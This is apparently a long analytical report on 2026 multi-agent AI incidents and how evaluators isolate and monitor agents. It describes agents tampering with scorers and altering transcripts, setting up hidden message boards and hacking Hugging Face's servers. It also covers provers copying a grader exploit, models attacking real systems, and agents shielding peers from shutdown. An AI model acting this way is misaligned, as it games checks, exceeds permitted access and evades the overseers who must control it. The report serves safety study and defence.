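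The agents therefore spent days trying to solve a problem that did not exist. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its calculated flag, because they thought the scorer would find the flag in its transcript and disqualify it. They mainly tried to replace the target software with an easier version, tamper with the scorer, and alter the records of what they had done. Some did alter small parts of their transcripts, which made the later investigation harder.

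The agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of other runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. The first explanation, which Fortune (2026) reported in July, was that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents were more interested in the scorer, since many already had their answers or were sure that their task had no legitimate solution.

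### A coordinator that nobody appointed

The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. In its first message, it asked for ideas about a vulnerability that turned out not to help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Agents often asked questions and made requests that first evening. Some found others with exactly the same task and formed teams with them.

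About ten hours after the first message, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 arrived. It had a much larger remaining budget, so it could work for longer. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The new agent soon complained in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts" and began telling other agents what to work on.

The successor sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board during its active periods, with its share falling from about 20 percent on 9 July to about 5 percent by 11 July. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from the successor, either directly or through other agents. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about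 15 to 50 percent.

The successor was important, but even at its most active it made only about a fifth of the assignments. People had appointed the lead of the thousand-agent Fermat team, but here an agent could become a coordinator by handing out work that others were willing to do. As a result, the shared store contained several overlapping trees of delegation. During the attack on Hugging Face, other agents took over as coordinators and divided the work into "lanes". One of them, JAN183411, was the first agent to run its own commands on the company's servers.

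A group like this can survive the loss of any one coordinator, but not so easily the loss of all of them. An AI analysis identified eleven agents as the most important coordinators of the attack, and all eleven had stopped by early on 12 July. The attack faded after that, perhaps partly because the agents were also finding little of use about the scorer.

### Mailboxes, holds and signatures

A board that everyone can write to soon becomes too long to read. On 9 July, an agent reported that the list of messages had reached 14 megabytes. At about four characters per token, that is about 3.5 million tokens, more than three times what fits in a one-million-token context. The agent created a personal mailbox so that replies would not get lost in the main list, but nobody used it.

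Five hours later, another agent had the same problem and seems to have reinvented the mailbox. It told other agents how to use it, and a few did. When another mailbox appeared later that day, an agent inspected it and copied the idea within about seven minutes. This is unusually good evidence of how a convention spread, because Wijk and colleagues could follow it through the agents' reasoning. On Moltbook, by contrast, researchers could see that agents used the same phrase but not why they used it.

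The agents also developed rules for using shared resources. An agent could claim a piece of work as its "owner", write HOLD to ask others to wait, or VETO a plan. These rules sometimes worked well. In one team, only agent B was supposed to write to one of the shared files. When the file disappeared and B did not respond, agent D considered whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It looked for a precedent, announced a countdown, and replaced the file only when nobody objected. B later thanked D for taking over.

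In another case, an agent proposed a riskier action and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. None answered, so it went ahead. Agents also ignored each other's holds, overwrote each other's work and complained about it. OpenAI quotes a message about one agent that kept blocking a shared queue and ignored requests to pause.

Anyone could post under any name, which became a problem on 13 July when one agent accidentally impersonated another. Agents then began to add digital signatures to their messages, which others could check against a key the sender had posted earlier. By the end of that day, 19 agents had posted keys and sent 429 signed messages. But a signature proved only that a message came from whoever had posted the key, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it.

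As with the Fermat lead's tables, the model's training data probably included such practices, but the agents still had to persuade each other to adopt them. The rules probably spread because they solved problems that had just slowed the agents down.

### Agents that put their own tasks at risk

The agents could learn some things only through tests that put their own runs at risk. For example, an agent that tested whether its target software would restart might destroy the software and be unable to finish its task. Wijk and colleagues call such tests "self-risking experiments".

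Coordinators appointed recruiters to find volunteers for these tests, preferably agents whose budgets had nearly run out. Recruiters could be insistent. When one agent promised to take part and then tried to delay, another told it that it had nothing to lose because it was poisoned, and that the results would "save hundreds". The first agent's reasoning suggests that it gave in, though Wijk and colleagues could not tell whether it carried out the test. In another case, the agent giving permission told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath".

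Early on 9 July, an agent offered to try to trigger a restart and promised to report back. Its transcript ends just after the test. The others waited ten minutes, decided that the damage was permanent, and told everyone not to repeat the test. The group learned from the failure only because other agents were watching.

Most volunteers gave up less than these words suggest. Many had little budget left, a task they thought impossible, or a transcript they expected the scorer to reject. Agents also weighed the risk to themselves. One proposed leaving behind a small program that would report on the scorer after the agent had finished. Several others tried this, but the agent that proposed it removed its own program minutes before submitting because it judged the risk too high.

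Even so, Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free-riding, in which an agent uses others' work and gives nothing back. Agents usually shared discoveries without asking for anything in return, and explicit trades were rare.

### Why nearly everyone joined the attack

Before the early hours of 11 July, about 20 percent of the agents on the board were working on Hugging Face. After an agent posted a confirmed way to get data out of the company's servers, the share rose to more than 90 percent within hours.

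This figure refers to 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Some of them took part only briefly. Ninety percent of 533 is 480, so at most about 220 of the 700 attackers had arrived more recently.

For 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI system sorted the reasons in their transcripts. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
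|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure that the group could use | 66 |
| Exploring to see what turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check this analysis carefully. It ranked the scorer first for about 60 percent of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records first for about 30 percent. The earlier explanation, that the agents wanted answers, was therefore incomplete but not wrong. OpenAI's account still describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident.

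Only a quarter of these agents mentioned an assignment, so the attack did not spread mainly through orders. Each agent could read about the method on the board and decide to use it. The coordinators became more important afterwards, when hundreds of agents had to avoid duplicating each other's work.

The agents may also have followed each other. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Unlike the majority in De Marzo's experiments, the majority here had a method that worked, and most of the agents shared a model and a goal. These influences can't be separated using the records alone. An experiment could separate them by showing some agents only the method and others both the method and the number of agents already using it.

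### Hesitation and refusal

The agents often recognised that they should not be taking part in the attack. Many described it as outside the task, and some called it unethical. OpenAI gives examples of agents that left, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." It also says some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But fewer than 10 percent of the 533 established members stayed out of the attack, and some of those may have been busy with other work.

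More often, agents ruled out one tactic and continued with the rest. One agent with access to an email account asked on the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed the email has the same name as the one that had found the exposed credentials and the first way into Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious.

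Other agents could also remove an agent's doubts. One agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another then posted GO on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the post as permission, although no person had authorised anything.

None of the agents reported the attack to a human. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting was not part of their task, and others saw no way to do it. OpenAI had given them a server they could misuse to contact each other, but apparently no obvious way to contact a person.

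### How emergent was it?

No one designed the board, its coordinators or its rules, but OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI believes the agents began using hidden channels because they generalised from this training. An agent that has learned to solve problems with teammates may look for teammates even when it hasn't been given any.

Training could also have contributed in a second way. According to the technical report, the agents behind the July board came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use. If information from that board helped agents complete training tasks, the training would have rewarded them for using it. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication became more frequent during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. It has not shown how much of this increase came from rewarded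 use of the board and how much from ordinary training in teamwork.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If direct reward was the main cause, closing hidden channels during training might prevent most of the behaviour. If agents generalise from permitted teamwork, they would also have to learn when not to cooperate. OpenAI says it is now building training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

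Wijk and colleagues did not study how the behaviour arose, because the terms of their investigation excluded it. One researcher told them that training in collaboration could explain why agents treated each other's messages as instructions. Wijk and colleagues also noticed that agents could understand messages that seemed far too brief, and suggested that copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks already share much of the context. This would make it easier for them to organise than for strangers.

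The agents started at least two boards on 8 July, and those that started the second didn't know about the first. They also apparently invented the mailbox twice. This repetition suggests a general tendency rather than one agent's lucky idea. GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined too, but OpenAI has not published how many agents of each model it launched, so outsiders cannot compare how readily the two models joined. A clear test would be to run versions of one model, with and without training in teamwork, in a sealed copy of the environment and count how many start a board.

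### What the collaboration achieved

OpenAI says the board let agents pool their work and achieve far more than any one of them might have alone. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached by itself.

Their best example is the research on the scorer. An agent stopped running after it submitted its answer, so even a very capable agent could not see on its own what the scorer did next. With the board, one agent could leave a program behind and others could read the program's report. After many failed attempts, at least half a dozen agents helped one volunteer, whose program revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

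Discoveries also stayed on the board after the agents that made them had stopped. Later agents copied the first wave's practice of signing messages. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access.

But Wijk and colleagues are unsure how much of the coordination was useful. During the period studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer. The difficulty of the milestones is also hard to judge, and some of the coordination may have distracted agents from their goals. For example, agents saw patterns in the restarts that were not there, predicted the next wave and persuaded others to hurry, but the wave did not come.

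The board may even have lowered the agents' scores. It spread the method of calculating the flags, but also the belief that submitting them would not work. An agent that had worked out its flag alone, and had not read about the supposed check, might have submitted it and passed. The group could not easily discover its mistake, because agents learned nothing about their results after submitting. Zollman's researchers had results, though misleading ones, while these agents relied on what they had read and told each other.

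No comparison group had the same models and budgets but no board, so we cannot tell from the incident how much communication added. Other conditions clearly mattered. OpenAI later measured how often its models compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. A shared server was therefore not enough to produce an attack of this kind. The agents also had impossible tasks, very large budgets and fewer safeguards than usual.

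### Disagreement about how serious it was

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, drew a more alarming conclusion in a personal essay. She had expected to find that a few agents had broken out separately and tried to steal answers. She wrote that, compared with the simple cheating of six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full takeover by AI systems. The changes that concerned her were the number of agents, their willingness to make sacrifices for each other, the length and ambition of their projects, and their efforts to alter records.

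Some readers asked how agents could take over within six months without most of the means, such as weapons or robots. Another reader explained that Cotra's prediction for that period was narrower, that agents will probably become able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and keep it running. Such a group could then weaken the systems meant to detect it and recruit more capable models as the company developed them. Control of the company, and perhaps of governments that depended on its models, would come later.

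Another reply questioned whether "rogue" was the right word, arguing that the agents were trying very hard to pass a test and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the scorer all helped them do that. The evidence on motives mostly supports this description. Wijk and colleagues found that agents altered their transcripts to deceive an automatic scorer, but found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive people.

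A group can still do serious harm while pursuing an ordinary goal. Some agents had also begun collecting access and credentials for the group, whether or not this helped their own tasks. However, Cotra's "more than halfway" is an impression, not a measurement. The agents made little effort to hide from people, and most of their activity ended when their runs did. A lasting operation would have to overcome both limitations. But agents reused the leftover material on 19 July, which shows that a shared store can preserve part of a group's work after its members' runs end.

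## Google DeepMind's hundred provers and the spread of a cheat

None of the OpenAI agents reported the attack on Hugging Face to a person, and they had no obvious way to do so. In an experiment at Google DeepMind, the agents had an official place to complain. When some of them started cheating, about a quarter of the group objected without being asked, but they failed to stop it. Within 27 minutes, the cheats had used up every remaining problem.

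Google DeepMind described the experiment in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, published on 3 September 2026. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers set out to study how a large group of agents collaborates, not whether it would cheat.

### The conference

The group consisted of 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with its own isolated environment and the persona of a mathematician. The researchers asked the agents to act like participants in a scientific conference and write Lean proofs for 71 problems (Kumari, 2026, *Can AI agents police each other?*). The problems ranged from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*).

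The agents had four channels:

- a public board for questions and findings
- private messages
- a shared library, to which the system automatically added every accepted proof
- a feedback channel for sending bug reports and complaints to the organisers

An automatic grader decided whether to accept each proof, and the first accepted proof closed the problem to the other agents. The agents were supposed to share techniques while competing for credit. Their instructions said that proofs had to be genuine and that the system would detect any attempt to get around the checks, but only the grader enforced this rule, and nobody read the feedback channel during the run.

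### Twenty-seven minutes

The run started at 11:18 UTC. By 12:15 the agents had solved 37 problems with valid proofs. Then an agent called prover-theta, which was stuck, found that the grader could accept a proof of something trivial in place of a proof of the real problem. By 12:43 the grader had accepted fake proofs of all 34 remaining problems, about one every 50 seconds.

The cheat spread first through the library. Agents that went there to learn good techniques found the fraudulent proofs, worked out how they had passed, and copied the method into their own reference files. Agents then spread it further through private messages. Every proof in the library had already passed the grader, so an agent that found the cheat there could see that it worked, while an agent that learned of it by message had only the sender's claim.

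Clark gives the researchers' division of the agents into four groups:

| Group | Agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Ignored the rule and used the cheat |
| Converts | 5 | Hesitated or refused, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to use it and acted against it |
| Unaware | 62 | Never noticed it |

Fourteen percent of the agents cheated, but most of the others never learned of the cheat. Of the 38 agents that knew of it, 14 used it, or 37 percent, which better reflects how tempting it was. With more problems and more time, the number of cheats would probably have grown.

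The converts changed their minds after watching what happened to others. One had seen fraudulent proofs pass without penalty and concluded that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Others had been working on genuine proofs when a cheating agent claimed the problem first with a fraction of the effort. As the problems ran out, claiming each remaining one became more urgent, and one agent wrote that it had to speed up its cheating.

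### What the whistleblowers achieved

The opposition used the same channels as the cheats.

| Response | What agents did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | Prover-beta examined the library after losing a difficult problem, and prover-rho reproduced the flaw in a test file | Showed that the grader was accepting fraudulent proofs |
| Private warnings | Prover-beta wrote to three other agents | Explained the fraud to them, but left the proofs in the library |
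| Public warnings | Prover-rho posted on the board and told others not to use the cheat | Informed the group, but saved no problems |
| Complaints | Several agents asked the organisers to disqualify the cheats and reopen the problems | None during the run, because the researchers read them only afterwards |
| Proposed fixes | Agents suggested comparing the theorem that Lean had checked with the original problem, in a separate environment | Identified a sound remedy that the agents had no power to install |

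At least one of prover-rho's warnings came too late to help. Prover-rho wrote in the same post that cheats had already "solved" all the problems. An earlier warning might have been risky too, because an agent that explains a cheat to expose it also teaches it to every reader, including agents willing to use it.

Prover-beta stopped proving theorems until the organisers restored the system's integrity. In a race, such a boycott works against its own purpose, because every honest agent that withdraws leaves more of the problems to the cheats. A boycott can put pressure on organisers only if they notice it.

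The proposed fixes were the most useful response. Some of the agents that proposed them had also cheated, so the whistleblowers and the converts overlapped. The flaw was in the software around Lean, not in Lean itself. Anthropic's Fermat team had avoided this kind of flaw by using a comparator to confirm that its final theorem matched the standard statement.

According to The Next Web, the DeepMind researchers argue that repairing the grader would not have been enough, because agents looking for flaws would stay ahead of the people fixing them. This argument is convincing for tasks such as writing a report, where no program can fully define success, but less so in this case, because a full comparison of the theorems would have blocked this particular cheat.

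The researchers instead draw on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as pastures and fisheries. They regard the library as a shared resource and recommend that agents help make its rules, with penalties that increase for repeated violations. For example, the system could first remove a fraudulent proof and reopen the problem, then suspend the agent if it submitted another. But competing agents could challenge honest proofs just to get problems reopened, so each challenge would need evidence that software could check, such as prover-rho's test file.

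They also argue against taking away agents' communication channels, because this "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels", in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*. OpenAI's agents have set up such channels more than once. Besides their board on the package server, they used a German wiki to share answers and ways around restrictions, making more than 15,000 edits, as Mint's *OpenAI bots took control of German website, found ways to bypass restrictions* reports. When a moderator deleted their pages, they created backups.

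The experiment does not test this argument, however, because it had no group without channels. Without the library, prover-theta could still have cheated, but other agents would have had to discover the method themselves or hear about it in a message. Operators could also keep the library but hold each proof for a second check before publishing it, which would make it much harder for a cheat to spread there.

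### When a behaviour dies out

Epidemiologists use a simple standard model to calculate how the pattern of links affects spread. In this model, an agent that uses the cheat passes it along each of its links at a rate β and gives it up at a rate δ, after which it can pick it up again. Whether the cheat persists depends on the ratio β/δ and on a single number, ρ, that describes the graph.

ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's matrix, a square table with a 1 for each pair of linked agents and a 0 for every other pair. Roughly, it is the factor by which the number of routes through the graph grows with each step. If every agent has d links, each agent has d one-step routes and d² two-step routes, so ρ = d.

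Van Mieghem (2014), in *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks*, derives the threshold from an inequality. If v_j is the probability that agent j is using the cheat, and a_kj is the matrix entry for agents k and j, then

dv_j/dt ≤ β Σ_k a_kj v_k − δ v_j

The first term on the right is the rate at which neighbours pass on the cheat, and the second is the rate at which the agent drops it. The true rate of change can be lower because a neighbour cannot recruit an agent that is already cheating. Across the whole graph, the right-hand side can grow no faster than at the rate βρ − δ. If this is negative, the cheat dies out exponentially, which happens when

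β/δ < 1/ρ

The table compares this threshold for 100 agents in different arrangements.

| Graph | ρ | Threshold 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 connected to each other | 99 | 1/99 ≈ 0.010 |
| Ten separate groups of ten | 9 | 1/9 ≈ 0.111 |
| The ten groups, with one link between two of them | 9.11 | 0.110 |
| The ten groups, with single links joining them in a ring | 9.22 | 0.108 |

Suppose agents use a cheat for an hour on average and pass it along any given link about once every 20 hours, so β/δ = 0.05. In the fully connected population, the first cheating agent passes it to about five others before giving it up (99 × 0.05 = 4.95), so the cheat spreads. In a group of ten, the first agent passes it to fewer than one other on average (9 × 0.05 = 0.45), so the cheat dies out.

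*An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) uses the usual definition of the threshold, in which a behaviour dies out below it and can break out across the network above it. Van Mieghem shows that 1/ρ is a cautious estimate of the exact threshold. A behaviour with a ratio below 1/ρ always dies out, but one with a ratio slightly above 1/ρ may still die out. The estimate is very accurate for a fully connected graph and less accurate for a star, as *Improved Bounds on the Epidemic Threshold of Exact SIS Models* (Azizan Ruhi, Thrampoulidis and Hassibi, 2016) also notes.

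### One link between groups

Linking one agent in a group of ten to one agent in another such group barely changes the threshold. If x is the eigenvector weight of each linked agent and y is the weight of each of the other nine agents in its group, then ρy = 8y + x and ρx = 9y + x. These give ρ² − 9ρ − 1 = 0, so ρ = (9 + √85)/2 ≈ 9.11.

The link matters much more for how far a successful cheat can spread. A cheat infectious enough to survive in a group can reach at most ten agents without the link and twenty with it. If single links join all the groups in a ring, it can reach all hundred. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a person who knows only a few athletes and a few film stars but can carry a disease from one close-knit circle to the other. An operator who watches only the agents with the most links would miss an agent in this position.

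The cheat also spreads slowly across a single link. If β is 0.2 per hour, it takes five hours on average to cross, even if the agent at one end uses it the whole time. This delay could give an operator time to find the cheat and cut the link. A library that every group can read removes the delay and effectively merges the groups.

### Agents that judge what they copy

Prakash and colleagues also consider populations in which some members become "vigilant", meaning that they can neither catch the infection nor pass it on. In the example with 100 connected agents and β/δ = 0.05, about 80 percent of the agents would have to resist the cheat to stop it from spreading, which would reduce the average number of recruits from 4.95 to about one. If only 24 percent resisted, the average would be 3.8. Even if all the agents refused as often as the 38 in DeepMind's experiment that knew about the cheat,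 the average would be about 1.8. The rates are invented, but the example shows that a cheat can spread even when most agents would refuse to use it.

DeepMind's prover-beta became a whistleblower because it came across the cheat. The epidemic model does not allow for this, because in that model an infected neighbour can only infect an agent, and vigilance develops for other reasons. Among DeepMind's agents, each additional fraudulent proof could lead an agent that read it either to cheat or to oppose the cheating, depending on how that agent reasoned.

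Van Mieghem's equations also assume constant rates, but the rates changed during this run because the converts grew more willing to cheat as they saw others succeed and fewer problems remain. A cheat may therefore spread slowly until agents have seen enough others use it without being punished, and then spread quickly, much as most of the agents on OpenAI's board joined the attack within hours of seeing a method that worked. Punishing the first few cheats quickly could prevent this, even if the graph stayed the same.

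Agents also don't have to forget a cheat. The fraudulent proofs stayed in the library, agents saved the method in their own files, and prover-theta recorded it for future runs. If agents never drop a behaviour, δ is zero and no threshold protects the population. Removing the proofs from the library would help only partly, because the method would remain in the agents' files.

Copies of one model may also find the same flaw without any contact. Someone looking only at the outcome might mistake this for contagion, as with the cascades on Moltbook.

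Honest mistakes can spread through the same channels. An agent may copy a wrong result because it looks well supported, as happened with the belief about the scorer on OpenAI's board. Such a mistake may spread more slowly than a cheat because it offers no unfair advantage, but other agents also have less reason to investigate it.

### How far to trust agents that report each other

The Next Web reports that the whistleblowing recurred in several independent runs, so it was not a fluke. But those runs used one model and one kind of task, and the conditions were unusually favourable to reporting. The instructions clearly banned cheating, the fraudulent proofs were visible to everyone, and an agent could confirm the flaw by running a test.

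Honest agents also had something to gain from reporting cheating, because a cheating agent took problems away from them. Prover-beta started investigating after it lost one. On OpenAI's board, by contrast, agents benefited from each other's discoveries, and none reported the attack. The two cases also differed in the models and in whether agents had a feedback channel, so rivalry may not be the main reason for the contrast. Still, an agent might not report another if both would lose credit.

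Some agents may have behaved better because they suspected a test. Prover-phi guessed that the researchers had chosen the open problems to see whether agents would cheat. Operators cannot count on this in ordinary work, where agents may think nobody is watching.

In another study, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and UC Santa Cruz tested seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, and found that agents may protect each other. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that agents in charge of other agents may give inaccurate assessments if they think a poor review could lead to a shutdown. Dawn Song, the lead author, warned that a monitor that did this would undermine the whole system of oversight. Critics quoted in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) replied that the result may reflect how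 the researchers structured the experiment more than cooperation between agents.

The two studies are compatible, since the same model could be strict in one situation and lenient in the other. DeepMind's agents could report rivals for breaking a rule they all knew, while the Berkeley and Santa Cruz agents had to judge a peer's performance when the peer's survival was at stake.

Adding more agents does not solve this problem if they share one model and its blind spots. If every copy fails to recognise the same 10 percent of cheats, at least that 10 percent will go unreported, however many copies are watching. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson raises a similar concern that misbehaviour itself may appear in many copies at once.

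Reports from agents are therefore useful as an extra alarm, but not as the only safeguard. Someone also has to respond quickly, since a person who checked the complaints once an hour could have missed the entire episode in DeepMind's experiment. Software could pause submissions as soon as an agent supplied a test that reproduced the flaw, and leave the decision about penalties to people.

Researchers could test how reliable such reports are by planting a known flaw and varying the model, the competition between agents, and whether anyone answers complaints. They would also need runs without cheating to see how often agents make false accusations.

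## How evaluators isolate groups of agents during frontier model tests

Google DeepMind wanted its provers to share their work, but in most tests of new models, evaluators want each agent to work alone, even though they run thousands at the same time. A test such as ExploitGym has hundreds of tasks, and evaluators need many attempts at each because an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet.

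Evaluators also switch off some safeguards for these tests. Developers normally protect released models with classifiers, programs that detect and block prohibited requests such as writing malware. With the classifiers on, a cybersecurity test would measure them rather than the model's abilities, which developers have to know before they can design the classifiers. Evaluators therefore run very large numbers of the most capable models in their least restricted versions.

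Isolation protects the outside world and also keeps the score valid. If 100 agents attempt the same task in isolation, and each has a 5 percent chance of solving it, about five will succeed. If they can all copy the first solution, there is a 99.4 percent chance (1 − 0.95^100) that all 100 will pass. The evaluators would then mistake the group's ability for that of a single agent.

### Separate sandboxes with shared services

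Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI gave each run its own container (an isolated software environment) and controlled its network access separately, according to OpenAI's technical report. Some runs also had a cache of web pages. The package server meant to strengthen the boundary around the whole population weakened the boundary between agents, who turned it into a message board.

A container keeps one agent out of another's files, but it can't control a service outside both containers. Two agents are isolated only if neither can change anything the other can observe.

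| Shared service | What agents need it for | How it can connect them | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package server | Installing software | One agent leaves something that others can see | A read-only copy, or packages installed before the run |
| Web cache | Reading web pages | One agent's requests change what others find | A fixed copy, stored before the run |
| Activity log | Recording what agents did | Agents can read each other's entries | A log that agents cannot read |
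| File storage | Saving work | Agents open each other's files | Separate storage for each run |

OpenAI's first repair, on 5 and 6 July, left such a connection in place, although engineers removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable parts of the server and restricted the requests that agents could make.

The second repair was more extensive. On 20 July, staff disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI then removed the package server from this research environment and required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine, which separates an agent from the underlying computer more strongly than a container does. OpenAI also blocked all outgoing network access at first.

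Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the sandboxed agents had not needed access to a caching proxy, a server that fetches and stores material for them. OpenAI says some tasks required packages or web pages. Its decision to remove the server suggests that Keirstead was at least partly right, since engineers can install packages before a run. But replacing shared services takes time, and in mid-August a significant number of workloads had not yet moved to the new environment.

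Isolation between agents also matters during training, when rewards can reinforce the use of hidden channels. OpenAI examined one of the training runs behind the July model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

### Layers, alarms and pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI now puts two sets of network controls around high-risk agents, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster. It also prevents workloads from changing their own network boundaries. If each set has a 1 percent chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01 percent. But if both depend on the same server or login, one flaw can defeat them together, and the chance stays close to 1 percent.

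OpenAI also changed how it responds to alarms. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a goal of alerting staff within 30 minutes after monitors find something concerning. If the alarm is for a likely violation of a critical boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

The new rule reverses the burden of proof, so the staff who let the message-board run continue on 27 June would have needed a good reason to do so. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI designed the monitoring with the incident in mind, and the problem in June was that staff didn't decide to stop the run, not that they lacked an alert.

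An hour may also be too long. It would probably have been fast enough for the Hugging Face attack, which took days to develop, but Google DeepMind's cheating provers used up all their remaining problems in 27 minutes. In August, OpenAI was still working on software to end a test automatically if nobody answered an alert, and on tools to stop all runs of a particular task or type of agent at once. Stopping runs together matters when agents cooperate, because if staff shut down only one agent, the others can continue its work.

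These measures have increased computing use and interrupted work on some models. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a workload adds about 20 percent to its inference computing (the computing needed to run a model), although the figure varies widely. Immediately after the incident, the company paused its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack and of models derived from it.

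OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier pause, made for a different reason, when the company withdrew staff access to a long-running model after it failed in ways that existing tests had not detected. The company restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions.

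### When agents are allowed to talk

The Navier–Stokes run began on 1 September, about six weeks after OpenAI started to rebuild its research environment. The agents in this run were supposed to communicate, so the important boundary was the one around each group.

Operators can treat any message between individually isolated agents as a warning sign, but when agents are isolated as a group, messages among them are normal and operators have to judge what they contain. Agents in a group can also combine their permissions. If one agent can read a confidential file and another can send data outside, they can leak the file together, though neither could alone. Operators therefore have to decide what the whole group may do, as well as each member.

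Evaluators also have to control what passes between groups. OpenAI's researcher Dan Roberts compared the staff's role in the Navier–Stokes run to that of "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups", according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. When insights travel in consolidated prompts, people can inspect an idea before another group receives it. But if they miss a false result or a cheat, the prompt can spread it to several groups at once, including groups that would not otherwise have encountered it.

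OpenAI says only that it maintained the same strict safeguards as in its other frontier evaluations, "including monitoring and isolation". It has not said whether groups shared a web cache or file storage, whether a person read each consolidated prompt, or whether the monitors raised any alarms. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the planned exchanges were the only contact between groups.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that teams of the company's strongest models continuously attack its research environment. They try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries, or communicate with agents they should be isolated from. The last of these tests addresses the weakness that agents exploited in May and July. Using teams is also more realistic than using single agents, because the Hugging Face attackers pooled their discoveries.

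### Open doors to the internet

The attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July it began reviewing transcripts and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. The models had been working in or with a test environment run by Irregular, a contractor. Anthropic had told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

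The incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. All four agents had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company instead, and broke into its systems. They didn't need to communicate to act alike, because they were copies of the same model facing the same faulty task. Separating agents does not prevent this kind of repetition, and one mistake in the outer boundary can affect every run.

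A fault in a contractor's test environment can also affect several developers. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a similar case at OpenAI, which also involved an Irregular environment and a fictional name that matched a real domain. Irregular traced the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed to the same fault in one test scenario. A contractor that serves several laboratories is therefore another shared service. The column recommends that evaluators record the exact configuration of every run so they can later tell a customer whether a newly discovered fault affected its tests.

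The three Claude models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued its attack. Claude Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that the internet was simulated and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warned against drawing firm conclusions because the cases were few and involved different tasks.

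Anthropic's assessment became more severe over time. On 30 July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is a model's tendency to behave as its developers intend. By 31 August, it also blamed motivated reasoning and the models' willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, it acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment of this severity. A properly sealed environment would have prevented these three incidents but not changed how the models reasoned.

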